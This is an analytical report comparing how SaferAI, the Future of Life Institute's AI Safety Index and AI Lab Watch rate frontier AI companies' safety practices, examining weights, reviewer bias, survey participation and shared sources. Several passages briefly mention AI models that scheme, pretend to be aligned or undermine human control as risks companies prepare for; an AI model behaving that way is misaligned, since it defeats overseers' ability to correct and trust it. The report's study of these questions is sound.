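SaferAI says this is because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. Meta commits in more detail to risk modelling (working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster) and to watching for new dangers after release. Google DeepMind's wording leaves more to its discretion. For example, its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release) "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI regards the other raters' assessments as complementary to its own.

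The detailed scores support this explanation but make Meta's advantage look fragile. Meta scored 41% for risk modelling and Google DeepMind 13%, a difference that adds 2.8 points to Meta's lead in the total. Meta gains another 1.3 points for its firmer commitment to stop development if its safeguards fail, and less than 1 for its monitoring for new risks. Google DeepMind gains back 2.5 points for its coverage of known risks, where it scored 43% to Meta's 18%, and some more for its safeguards.

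Meta describes its threat scenarios well, but its framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's framework also covers manipulation, AI systems that speed up AI research, and models that undermine human control. Someone who thinks losing control of AI is the most serious danger would probably prefer Google DeepMind's framework, even though it is vaguer. SaferAI's weights favour Meta very slightly.

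The Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks alone show a similarly small difference between Google DeepMind and Meta. In July 2026 its panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C−, a difference of 0.3 grade points. Google DeepMind's overall lead was 0.69 points, so more than half of it disappears when only frameworks count. SaferAI and the panel roughly agree about these two frameworks but disagree about how much else should count. The panel's grades are not fully independent of SaferAI's work, however.

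### Limits of scoring written policies

SaferAI scores what companies' frameworks say and assumes the companies will follow them. It acknowledges that this could underrate a company with strong internal practices and little documentation, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. SaferAI argues that it chose practices companies should document publicly, so a low score is a fair criticism of the framework even if the company does more in private. It adds that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but that this is part of what makes them useful for holding the company to account.

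This argument is a good defence of giving low scores to companies that say little, but it does not address companies that promise a lot and do less. SaferAI accepts that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company keeps its promises. An unkept promise can therefore raise a company's rank until somebody checks it.

SaferAI also scores whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company can earn credit for defining a danger threshold that is far too high, or for promising an audit by people who lack the expertise to do it. Amazon described its security measures over nearly three pages, naming particular encryption standards, and got 74% for them, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got 40%. Amazon's score mainly reflects how precisely it described its security, which may well be excellent. SaferAI says that judging quality would require internal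 documents and evidence that the safeguards work.

The results for smaller developers raise the same doubt. A company outside the five that all three ratings cover has the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that the leading companies could learn from the others. It also suggests that companies with less capable models can promise more because they face less pressure to carry out their promises.

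SaferAI tries to limit the effect of personal judgement by having several people review the scores and by publishing its reasons. The reviewers discussed the scores until little disagreement remained, but SaferAI's account of the process does not quantify their initial disagreement. A single researcher gave every company its first scores in three of the four dimensions, so a favourable general impression of one company could have affected up to three-quarters of its total. The published reasons make such a bias easier to find, but a reader would have to check a great many of them.

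SaferAI has a conflict of interest with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, because it helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third of the twelve. SaferAI discloses this wherever it discusses G42's result, and the final score of 24% is low. G42 scored zero for board oversight and 7% for risk tolerance. Still, an adviser who knows what the raters look for can help a company write a framework that scores well, whatever the company does in practice. G42 has the highest score for having a risk committee and for external audits, both of which are easy to add to a policy. The conflict does not affect the order of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the median is 18% with or without G42.

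A more serious problem with Anthropic's first place is that Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned it. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3, which no longer commits it to pausing on its own. Anthropic had scored 50% on the criterion about halting development, which is worth 3.25% of the total. Losing all of that credit would lower its total by 1.6 points and, if nothing else changed, put it just behind OpenAI, though other parts of the new policy could have raised its score. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, and the March scores are best read as a ranking of the policies companies had in 2025.

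## Expert panels grading a file of evidence

The experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index have much more freedom than SaferAI's scorers, who follow a fixed checklist. Each expert receives a file of evidence on every company, decides what in it matters most, and gives letter grades. Besides written frameworks, the experts consider things such as the tests a company has run, its treatment of employees who raise concerns, and its lobbying.

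### From evidence to grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute put the file together. For the summer 2026 edition they gathered model cards, research papers, policies, interviews and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, with 16 questions about whistleblowing. They preferred the companies' own documents, but used investigative journalism for what the companies had not disclosed.

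The staff sort this evidence into grading sheets, one for each domain. Of the 37 indicators, ten are for information sharing, nine for current harms, six for risk assessment, and four each for safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability.

The risk assessment sheet shows reviewers whether each company tested its model for dangerous capabilities and how hard it tried to draw them out. It also covers human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people do harm. The other three indicators cover whether outsiders tested the model before release, whether they reviewed the company's own tests, and whether the company pays them for finding flaws. Each reviewer gives each company one grade for the whole domain. The institute sets no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer may give the most weight to outside testing and another to the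 company's own tests. It asks reviewers to grade against absolute standards, so in principle all the companies could get an A, or all could get an F.

Seven reviewers graded the summer 2026 edition. Most are professors of computer science or AI, such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yi Zeng in Beijing. Robert Trager directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers grade only the domains they know.

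The Future of Life Institute converts the letter grades to grade points and averages them within each domain. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. In winter 2025, for example, the institute reported domain scores for Anthropic of 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average 2.67.

Since the domains count equally, an indicator counts for more in a domain that has fewer of them. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each safety frameworks indicator would count two and a half times as much as each information sharing indicator.

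The institute usually rounds down when it turns an average back into a letter, so a 2.65 is a C+ although a B− starts at 2.7. But OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 in summer 2026 is a C in the results table and a C+ in the text.

### What the averages hide

Individual grades are confidential. This may help reviewers to be frank, but nobody outside the institute can measure how closely they agree. A C could mean that every reviewer chose a C, or that half chose an A and half an F.

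The institute publishes some of the reviewers' comments anonymously, and a few show disagreement. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no one had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. How much these views changed the grades is unknown.

Judging by the average scores, five of the eight reviewers in the winter 2025 edition probably graded governance. Each letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so an average of five grades always has an even second decimal. All eight governance scores have one, and they do not fit four, six or seven graders. Seven of the eight information sharing scores also fit five graders. The exception is Meta's 0.85, which would fit four, so one reviewer may have skipped Meta. If that reviewer had given Meta a C, the company would have finished fifth instead of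 sixth.

If one of five reviewers raises a company's grade by a full letter in one domain, the company's overall score rises by 0.03. That was enough to change the order in the lower half of the winter 2025 table, where Z.ai beat Meta by 0.02. It would not have erased Anthropic's 0.36 lead over OpenAI. Even a reviewer who graded Anthropic a full letter too high in every domain would have added only 0.2 to its score.

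A bias that most of the reviewers share would be more serious, because averaging does not remove it. Russell, Revanur, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj have sat on all four panels. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. Some are openly alarmed. In a statement the institute published with the summer 2026 results, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". Reviewers who fear losing control of AI will probably grade every company harshly. That alone would not change the order, but it would change if they were also kinder to companies whose leaders share their fears.

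### The grades domain by domain

The table covers five companies in the summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, in that order. It leaves out current harms, which depends partly on tests of the models.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+, B, C+ | C, B, C+ | C−, C+, C+ | D, D, D+ | F, D, D− |
| Safety frameworks | C, C+, B− | C, C+, C+ | D+, C+, C | D+, D+, C− | D+, D+, D |
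| Existential safety | D, D, D+ | F, D, D+ | D−, D, D | F, F, F | F, F, F |
| Governance and accountability | A−, B−, B | C−, C+, C | D, C−, C− | D−, D, D+ | C−, D, F |
| Information sharing | A−, A−, B+ | B, B, B− | B, C, B− | D, D−, D+ | C+, C, D |

Anthropic led all six domains only once, in winter 2025. Even then, it led OpenAI by only 0.10 on safety frameworks and Google DeepMind by only 0.07 on existential safety. About a third of its overall lead over OpenAI came from information sharing.

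In summer 2026 OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment. The top three companies all got a C+, so the margin was less than half a grade point. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks, and the institute also credited OpenAI for using outside testers in varied ways. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models scheme and whether they can automate AI research, but Anthropic was also criticized for having no independent audit and making little use of outsiders.

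Anthropic had also lost an earlier advantage. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers praised it in summer 2025 as the only company to have run a human uplift trial, which concerned bioterrorism. By winter it had no such trial for its latest model, and in summer 2026 none of the nine companies had one.

Of the four indicators behind the governance grades, three concern whistleblowing and one concerns the company's legal structure. In summer 2025 the grades also covered lobbying, which the institute then moved to the information-sharing domain. That move may partly explain Anthropic's drop from A− to B−. Anthropic later rose to a B, probably because it had published its whistleblowing policy in the meantime, as it had said it would.

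Existential safety is the weakest domain in every recent edition. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it. The best grade in summer 2026 was still a D+. Reviewers rated the three leaders above the others mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers, but found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three.

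Removing this domain, which the main governance codes do not explicitly cover, would not have changed the order of the eight companies in the winter 2025 edition. Without the information sharing domain, Meta would have moved from sixth to fourth, though the top three would have stayed in place. Meta scored 0.85 in information sharing, the lowest of any company. The reviewers' reasons included its lobbying and its leaders' dismissal of extreme risks, as well as what it failed to disclose.

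### The halo effect

Berg and colleagues found a halo effect in investment ratings, where a general opinion of a company influences its scores on particular points. The same effect could occur on the panel. A reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company might grade its governance generously because of its research. The panel's working conditions allow this, since reviewers know which company they are grading, often grade it in several domains, and choose their own weights.

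Anthropic ranked first in every domain in winter 2025. A halo effect would produce this result, but so would Anthropic taking safety more seriously than its competitors, since a company with a large safety staff will tend to run more tests, write better policies and publish more research. The wide range of Anthropic's scores, from 1.22 to 3.74, does not show which explanation is right. Every company did badly on existential safety, so a halo effect would show in Anthropic's rank relative to the others.

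There is much less sign of a consistent order below the top three. When the other five companies are ranked separately in each of the six winter 2025 domains, Kendall's W is 0.10, while random orders would average 0.17. Leaving out the current harms domain raises it to 0.33, against a random average of 0.20. Meta, for instance, led these five on safety frameworks and came last on information sharing. Alibaba Cloud led them on governance and tied for last on risk assessment. Reviewers who graded mainly on reputation would have produced a more consistent order.

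That is weak evidence about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which took the top three places in all six domains. Reviewers may have stronger opinions about them. Each reviewer's grades would allow a proper check. If reviewers who graded Anthropic's research unusually generously were usually also generous about its governance, a halo effect would be likely. Berg and colleagues could estimate the effect because they had each agency's scores by category, but the Index gives only the average of all its reviewers' grades.

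### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Another way to look for a halo is to see how reviewers grade a company whose conduct has got worse in one respect. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Reviewers criticised the change sharply. One wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the summer 2026 edition's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse it. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B−.

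The reviewers also judged the new policy the most detailed of the nine companies' policies, with definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and an account of how harm could occur. They credited its provisions for a responsible officer, outside checks on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures, and outside reviews of its risk reports. The previous version already had the officer, and the winter panel had already given Anthropic credit for independent audits. The outside reviews of risk reports seem to be the most important new feature the reviewers named.

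A fair grader could have decided that the additions outweighed the loss. SaferAI's checklist gives little weight to halting development, so it would also have penalised the change only lightly. That weighting need not involve favouritism, though readers who think a promise to stop is the main point of a safety framework will find it hard to accept.

The rise may also have been tiny. Anthropic's winter score was 2.65, only 0.05 short of a B−. The winter scores for this domain are consistent with either four or six graders, and in both cases one reviewer could have made up the difference by raising a grade one step, say from a B− to a B. Two reviewers left the panel between the editions and Trager joined it, so the change could have come from the graders rather than the policy.

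OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too, which allows a rough comparison. OpenAI's framework stayed at a C+, Google DeepMind's fell from a C+ to a C, and Meta's rose from a D+ to a C−. Meta had little reputation for caution, so its rise suggests that a company's grade could improve without help from its reputation. Google DeepMind's fall is harder to explain, because reviewers gave it credit for covering manipulation, misalignment and the risks of using models internally, and still lowered its grade. They objected to its lack of audits and unclear decision-making, areas where Anthropic's policy is stronger, but they had also objected to its decision-making in winter.

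The episode is therefore weak evidence of a halo, and better evidence that a domain grade can hide a change the reviewers considered important. Someone who saw only the C+ and the B− would conclude that Anthropic's safety commitments had become stronger.

### Who answers the survey

In summer 2026, five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and they took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. In the winter 2025 edition, the five companies that answered also took the top five places, out of eight, and the chance of that would be 1 in 56.

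An evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows that only OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai answered the survey in summer 2025. The table gives each company's overall rank.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Z.ai (4), xAI (5) | Anthropic (1), Google DeepMind (2), OpenAI (3), Meta (6) |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI (2), xAI (4), Z.ai (6) | Anthropic (1), Google DeepMind (3), Meta (5), DeepSeek (7) |
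| Winter 2025 | Anthropic (1), OpenAI (2), Google DeepMind (3), xAI (4), Z.ai (5) | Meta (6), DeepSeek (7), Alibaba Cloud (8) |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic (1), OpenAI (2), Google DeepMind (3), Meta (4), Z.ai (5) | Alibaba Cloud (6), xAI (7), DeepSeek (8), Mistral (9) |

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta responded to its questions in 2024 only with pointers to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. The two companies that answered ranked fourth and fifth of six. In summer 2025, three of the seven companies answered, and their average rank was 4, the middle position. Anthropic did not answer and ranked first by a wide margin.

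Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already the top three before all of them had taken part, so answering cannot explain their positions. Among the other six companies in summer 2026, Meta and Z.ai answered and finished above the four that did not. If the order of those six were random, this would happen 1 time in 15. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

Answers might still raise a company's grade by giving reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Cumming wrote in the institute's December 2025 press release that the responses provided "critical new information". Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy at the time, but the policy it described in the survey received the best quality assessment of any company. Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from a D to a C−. Z.ai answered the survey again in 2026, but its governance grade fell from a D to an F.

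Answering is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company gets some credit for taking part, though probably only a little. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, getting an A instead of an F on this one would raise the overall score by 0.07. In 2024 the institute instead took one grade step off the transparency grade of any company that did not engage, which lowered its overall score by about 0.05. Differences this small can decide whether Z.ai finishes ahead of Alibaba Cloud, but not whether a company is near the top or the bottom.

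Another possible explanation is that companies willing to answer questions about safety are also more careful. The first two editions are hard to reconcile with this as a general rule, because the company the panel rated highest did not answer, while xAI did. A change of attitude within one company could still affect both how careful it is and whether it answers. Reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after its leadership changed, and the same change may have led it to answer.

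The changes in Meta's and xAI's ranks are weak evidence that answering the survey matters a great deal. Meta answered for the first time in 2026 and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. But DeepSeek, which has never answered, lost 0.55 points between those editions, slightly more than xAI's 0.52. Roughly a third of xAI's loss was in information sharing, where refusing the survey is one of ten things that count against a company. Meta gained 0.22 points, and on the other five domains it would already have been fourth in winter 2025.

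The previous round allows a similar comparison. Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering the survey in winter 2025, and their scores rose by 0.03 and 0.32. OpenAI, which had answered both times, gained 0.21, and DeepSeek gained 0.65 without answering either time. Other changes easily outweigh any effect of starting to answer. The institute could measure the effect directly by asking some reviewers to grade from a file without the survey responses.

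### Objections to the grades

The Chinese companies have the clearest grounds for complaint, since the Index rewards voluntary commitments and they work largely under binding rules. To reduce this bias, the institute has included a summary of Chinese regulation in every grading sheet since winter 2025. The summary separates national and local laws from voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance, and explains how much force each has. A company that breaks national rules can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, or lose its licence. Regulators also use some nominally voluntary standards to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding ones.

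Reviewers can give credit for Chinese regulation only where it addresses the same topics as the indicators. For instance, they praised the legal requirement to label AI-generated content. The summary reports no binding national rules on frontier risks, and all three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment in summer 2026.

Z.ai's overall score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 in the edition that introduced the summary, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02, the two largest gains in that edition. Yi Zeng joined the panel at the same time, so the summary may not account for all of the increase. In summer 2026 the summary was still in use and Zeng was still on the panel, but Z.ai's score fell to 0.88 and DeepSeek's to 0.47.

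There is also a disagreement of principle, which no summary can resolve, about whether to trust companies or regulators more. The institute asks its reviewers to decide for themselves whether a company is more likely to keep its voluntary promises or to follow laws still in draft. One reviewer called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". Someone who trusts regulators more than companies could reasonably prefer this, at least if the regulator has rules for the danger in question.

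Mistral, the French developer that came last in summer 2026, could make much the same argument. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, so a company there might see less need for a framework of its own. The institute can partly reply that its grading sheets also list the relevant parts of the EU's code of practice and of American state laws. Reviewers also gave Mistral low grades because its results on safety benchmarks were weak and its leaders played down or dismissed frontier risks.

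Small size might also excuse some developers' low grades. In 2024 the institute considered adding a third of a point for companies with far fewer staff or much less capable models. It dropped the idea to keep the grading simple, and reported that the bonus would not have changed the order.

A company that believes AI poses no risk of extinction could object that the Index partly measures agreement with the institute. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the score. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, written by the institute, against building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The institute defends grading existential safety on the grounds that leading researchers consider planning for it urgent. The endorsement is harder to justify as a measure of safety practice, though it is one of ten indicators in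 its domain and so can have little effect on a company's score. Z.ai's leadership endorsed the statement, yet the company got a C− for information sharing in that edition, below xAI and Google DeepMind.

The most general objection is that a company can do good work that the panel never sees. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, cannot verify what companies report, and has to assume official reports are true. It leaves out security, for example, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft. The survey gives companies a chance to fill such gaps, but their answers are also unverified.

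## One analyst's checklist of company actions

Zach Stein-Perlman did almost all the work on AI Lab Watch himself, including deciding what to look for, reading the companies' public material, scoring it and choosing the weights. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute divide this work among several people. Because he was the only rater, his scores don't hide disagreement in an average, but no one else's judgement offsets his mistakes. He published the score and weight of every category, so anyone can recalculate the totals and see which companies owe their rank to safety research.

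### From launch to last update

The site opened in beta on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that he had originally wanted it to get public attention. Weeks before the launch he realised that it probably would not, and he went ahead mainly to learn from feedback whether to continue. He thought a version built for publicity would need a credible organisation, recognised experts to do the scoring, and criteria that more people could accept and that focused less on existential risk. He expected somebody else to produce such a version soon, and the first AI Safety Index, which fits much of that description, came out that December.

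He rebuilt the scorecard in May 2025, and the new version no longer scored companies' internal governance. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, the same month as the last newsletter in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing.

His scores are therefore current only to 13 July 2025. xAI published its first model card after that date, so its 1% for risk assessment does not take the card into account. The weights are also dated, because Stein-Perlman based them on what mattered at the time. Companies had previously argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, but during 2025 they began to argue that some models were safe because of their safeguards. He might well give safeguards against misuse a weight of more than 12% today.

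### How he scored

Stein-Perlman grouped his criteria into seven categories, which AI Lab Watch defines roughly as follows:

- Risk assessment: testing whether models have dangerous capabilities, and preparing to check whether they will behave well when the stakes are high.
- Scheming risk prevention: preparing for models that pretend to be aligned and undermine safety measures to gain power, especially when the company uses them internally.
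- Boosting safety research: doing research on extreme risks, publishing it so that other companies benefit, and giving outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models.
- Misuse prevention: preparing to stop customers from using a model to cause a catastrophe, once a model could help them do it.
- Preparation for extreme security: being ready to protect models and code from the world's most capable hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research.
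- Risk information sharing: telling others about incidents, risks and capabilities.
- Planning: having a plan in case dangerous capabilities arrive soon and making them safe proves difficult.

Stein-Perlman weighted the criteria and categories by their importance for safety and by how much signal they provide. Important actions can be hard to assess from public information. In 2024 one reader argued that Google protects its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has had far more practice. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but he knew of no objective criterion based on public information that would capture it.

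Stein-Perlman did not take companies' announcements at face value. When the same reader said OpenAI deserved credit for promising 20% of its computing power to aligning superintelligent systems, he replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and might be quite little by 2027. In a June 2025 newsletter post for *AI Lab Watch*, he argued that companies' reports on their own tests mostly fail to support their claims, so publishing a report was evidently not enough to earn a high score for risk assessment.

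### The scores in July 2025

All figures are percentages, except the recomputed totals in the last row, which are points out of 100.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
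| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk information sharing | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recomputed total | 100 | 27.5 | 21.0 | 17.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Each total is the sum of a company's category scores, each multiplied by its weight. OpenAI, for example, gets 8.6 points from risk assessment, 5.2 from research, 2.6 from information sharing, 0.6 from misuse prevention and 0.4 from scheming prevention. Because the site rounds the category scores, a recomputed total could be off by up to half a point. That is presumably why DeepSeek's total is 1.5 here and 1% on the site.

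A category's weight is a poor guide to how much it separates the companies' scores. Scheming prevention has the second largest weight, but no company scored above 8% on it, so it adds at most 1.7 points to any company's total. Research has two-thirds as much weight but adds 9.5 points to Anthropic's total.

Four of the categories (scheming, misuse, extreme security and planning) are mostly about preparing for models more dangerous than those of the time. They make up 51% of the weight, and Google DeepMind leads on them with 4.3 points, ahead of Anthropic with 3.3 and OpenAI with 1.0. The other 49% is for testing models, supporting research and sharing information, which companies ordinarily describe in public. Anthropic earned 24.2 of its 27.5 points there. The low scores in the first four categories may mean that the companies had prepared very little, or that they had prepared more than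 they published.

### Changing the weights

In 2024, a reader asked for a way to try different weights, and Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet for it. The 2025 scores can be reweighted too. Where a category drops out of the table below, the remaining weights increase proportionally to total 100%.

| Weights | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 27.5 | 21.0 | 17.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
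| All categories equal | 25.6 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Without research | 20.9 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Without research and planning | 21.4 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

Weighting the categories equally leaves the top three in the same order. Dropping research cuts Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI from 3.6 points to 1.1. Google DeepMind stays ahead because it also did better on planning, scheming prevention and extreme security. Dropping both research and planning puts OpenAI ahead by 0.7 points, and dropping research and scheming prevention puts it ahead by about 0.5. Removing any other pair of categories leaves Google DeepMind second, so its place depends most on research.

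Meta ranked fourth because of its research, which supplied 3.9 of its 4.6 points. Without those points, it would fall below xAI and roughly level with Microsoft.

Anthropic would stay first if any one or two of the seven categories were removed. It outscored OpenAI in all seven, so no choice of weights could put OpenAI ahead. Google DeepMind outscored Anthropic in three categories, but those would have to count for about 73% of the total for it to pass Anthropic, and Stein-Perlman gave them 39%.

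The division between the top three companies and the other two is about as secure. Meta did not outscore any of the top three in any category. xAI outscored only Google DeepMind, and only on information sharing. That category would have to count for nearly 60% of the total before xAI could overtake Google DeepMind.

Without its research and planning categories, AI Lab Watch would rank these five companies in the same order as the panel in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The rank correlation between the two ratings would rise from 0.8 to 1. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the ratings disagreed about only two pairs of companies, and it is easy to find categories to remove once the scores are known. The panel also considered research, grading it together with planning as part of existential safety, and the institute has reused Stein-Perlman's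 list of companies' research. But credit for research matters most on AI Lab Watch in the two disputed pairs, Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Meta with xAI.

How much research should count is partly a matter of opinion. Research costs a company money, outsiders can read it, and competitors can use it to make their own models safer, none of which is necessarily true of a promise in a policy document. But a company can publish excellent research and still release its own models carelessly.

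Deciding what counts as safety research is also a problem. The 2024 scorecard described developers outside the leading group as publishing almost no research on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. A reader on LessWrong, the forum where Stein-Perlman discussed the project, objected that Meta had published dozens of papers labeled as alignment research. The reader thought these papers were about making models more capable, but wanted Stein-Perlman to explain how he decided which papers counted. In 2025 Stein-Perlman gave Meta 28% for research, while the Index panel gave it an F for existential safety.

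### Doubts about the numbers

Stein-Perlman described the scores and weights on the site as largely judgement calls and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". When he announced the new version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said that he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the site displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would have left out real information. Habryka, who helped design the site, argued that without numbers readers would face a huge amount of prose, whereas the table lets them find the categories where companies differ most.

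Habryka's defence works well for the individual category scores but less well for the totals. A reader who sees research scores of 68% and 0% knows which category to look at and can read the reasons given there. Totals of 21% and 17% don't show where the difference comes from, and different category weights can reverse their order.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to give a score based on guesswork. After other readers disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread answered him. Presumably a company that did everything on the list would get 100%, but Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment could result from many combinations of good and bad work. SaferAI, by contrast, explains what a 50% means. It seems safest to use Stein-Perlman's percentages to compare companies within a category, not to measure the share of the work a company has completed.

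### One rater compared with a panel

The main advantage of a single rater is consistency. Stein-Perlman applied one set of views to every company in every category. The Index's panel has different graders for different domains and editions, and each grader applies their own unstated weights.

Because Stein-Perlman is the only scorer, his errors do not average out. Meta's lead over xAI would have disappeared if he had scored Meta's research at 16% instead of 28%. It would take much larger errors to change the order at the top. OpenAI would tie with Google DeepMind if he had overrated Google DeepMind's research by 26 points, and Google DeepMind would tie with Anthropic if he had overrated Anthropic's risk assessment by 24 points.

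A general preference for one company could distort all of its scores at once. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2024 that he thought Anthropic was the best frontier developer on safety. He may have based that opinion on much the same evidence he later scored, but the opinion could also have made him judge new evidence more generously. Favouritism would explain Anthropic's whole lead over Google DeepMind only if it had inflated every one of Anthropic's scores by about 30%. That seems unlikely for a rater who gave the company 3% in two categories. He also criticised Anthropic in a 2024 post, which suggested that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic presents as a check on the company, might be powerless.

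A panel can also include people with different concerns. Stein-Perlman was concerned with existential catastrophe, and a reader of the first version complained that it concentrated on AI systems escaping human control without making this clear enough. Someone who cares about present-day harms or corporate governance, which the 2025 version left out, would have to collect the missing evidence themselves.

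## Where the ratings draw on the same sources

The Future of Life Institute bases two of the Index's six domains partly on work by SaferAI and by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch. All three raters also read many of the same company documents. Either overlap could make the ratings agree for reasons that have little to do with how careful the companies are. The direct borrowing has little effect on the overall order. The effect of the shared documents is harder to account for, because a reader cannot remove them and recalculate the ratings.

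### What the Index borrows

Borrowing between the ratings dates from summer 2025 at the latest. For its edition that summer, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's assessment of the companies' safety frameworks. The institute's reviewers saw SaferAI's percentages as of 24 June and had access to the quotations behind them. For the existential safety domain, the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' technical safety research.

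The link with SaferAI has since loosened. In winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute kept SaferAI's indicators but left all scoring to its own reviewers, and its grading sheets summarised the frameworks instead of listing SaferAI's percentages. The institute says SaferAI still supplied its underlying evidence for the summer 2026 edition. The institute also still uses Stein-Perlman's research list, adding newer work and companies he did not cover.

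The institute did all the documented borrowing. Stelling and colleagues cite the Index and AI Lab Watch as related work, but take their criteria from SaferAI's earlier research and their evidence from the frameworks. In describing its method, the institute mentions no staff, advisers or funders that it shares with the other two projects.

The table compares the borrowed material with the grades that the Index panel gave in the same domains in summer 2025.

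| Company | Frameworks: SaferAI, 24 June | Frameworks: Index panel | Research: AI Lab Watch | Existential safety: Index panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% | 2.15 | 68% | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | 34% | 2.00 | 37% | 0.67 |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 1.50 | 56% | 0.77 |
| Meta | 26% | 1.50 | 28% | 0.33 |
| xAI | 19% | 1.50 | 0% | 0.23 |

On existential safety, the panel ranked the five companies in the same order as Stein-Perlman's research scores. This was the only domain where it placed Google DeepMind above OpenAI. On frameworks, the panel agreed with SaferAI about the top two companies and gave the other three the same score.

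The ratings may match on existential safety because the research list influenced the reviewers, or because Stein-Perlman and the reviewers both judged the research correctly. The reviewers did have their own reasons for marking OpenAI down. It had lost most of its safety researchers and had not met its commitments to its Superalignment project, a research programme on controlling very capable AI.

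### The order without the borrowed domains

Removing the two borrowed domains from the summer 2025 Index leaves all seven companies in the same order, which suggests that borrowing does not explain the agreement between the ratings. The other four domains average about 3.2 for Anthropic, 2.5 for OpenAI, 2.1 for Google DeepMind, 1.4 for xAI and 1.1 for Meta. The borrowed domains contributed about 0.08 points of Anthropic's 0.54-point lead over OpenAI.

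Leaving out the two domains hardly changes the correlations between the ratings either. For the five companies that all three ratings cover, the Pearson correlation between the Index and SaferAI's July 2025 scores falls from 0.86 to 0.84, and the correlation between the Index and AI Lab Watch stays at 0.92.

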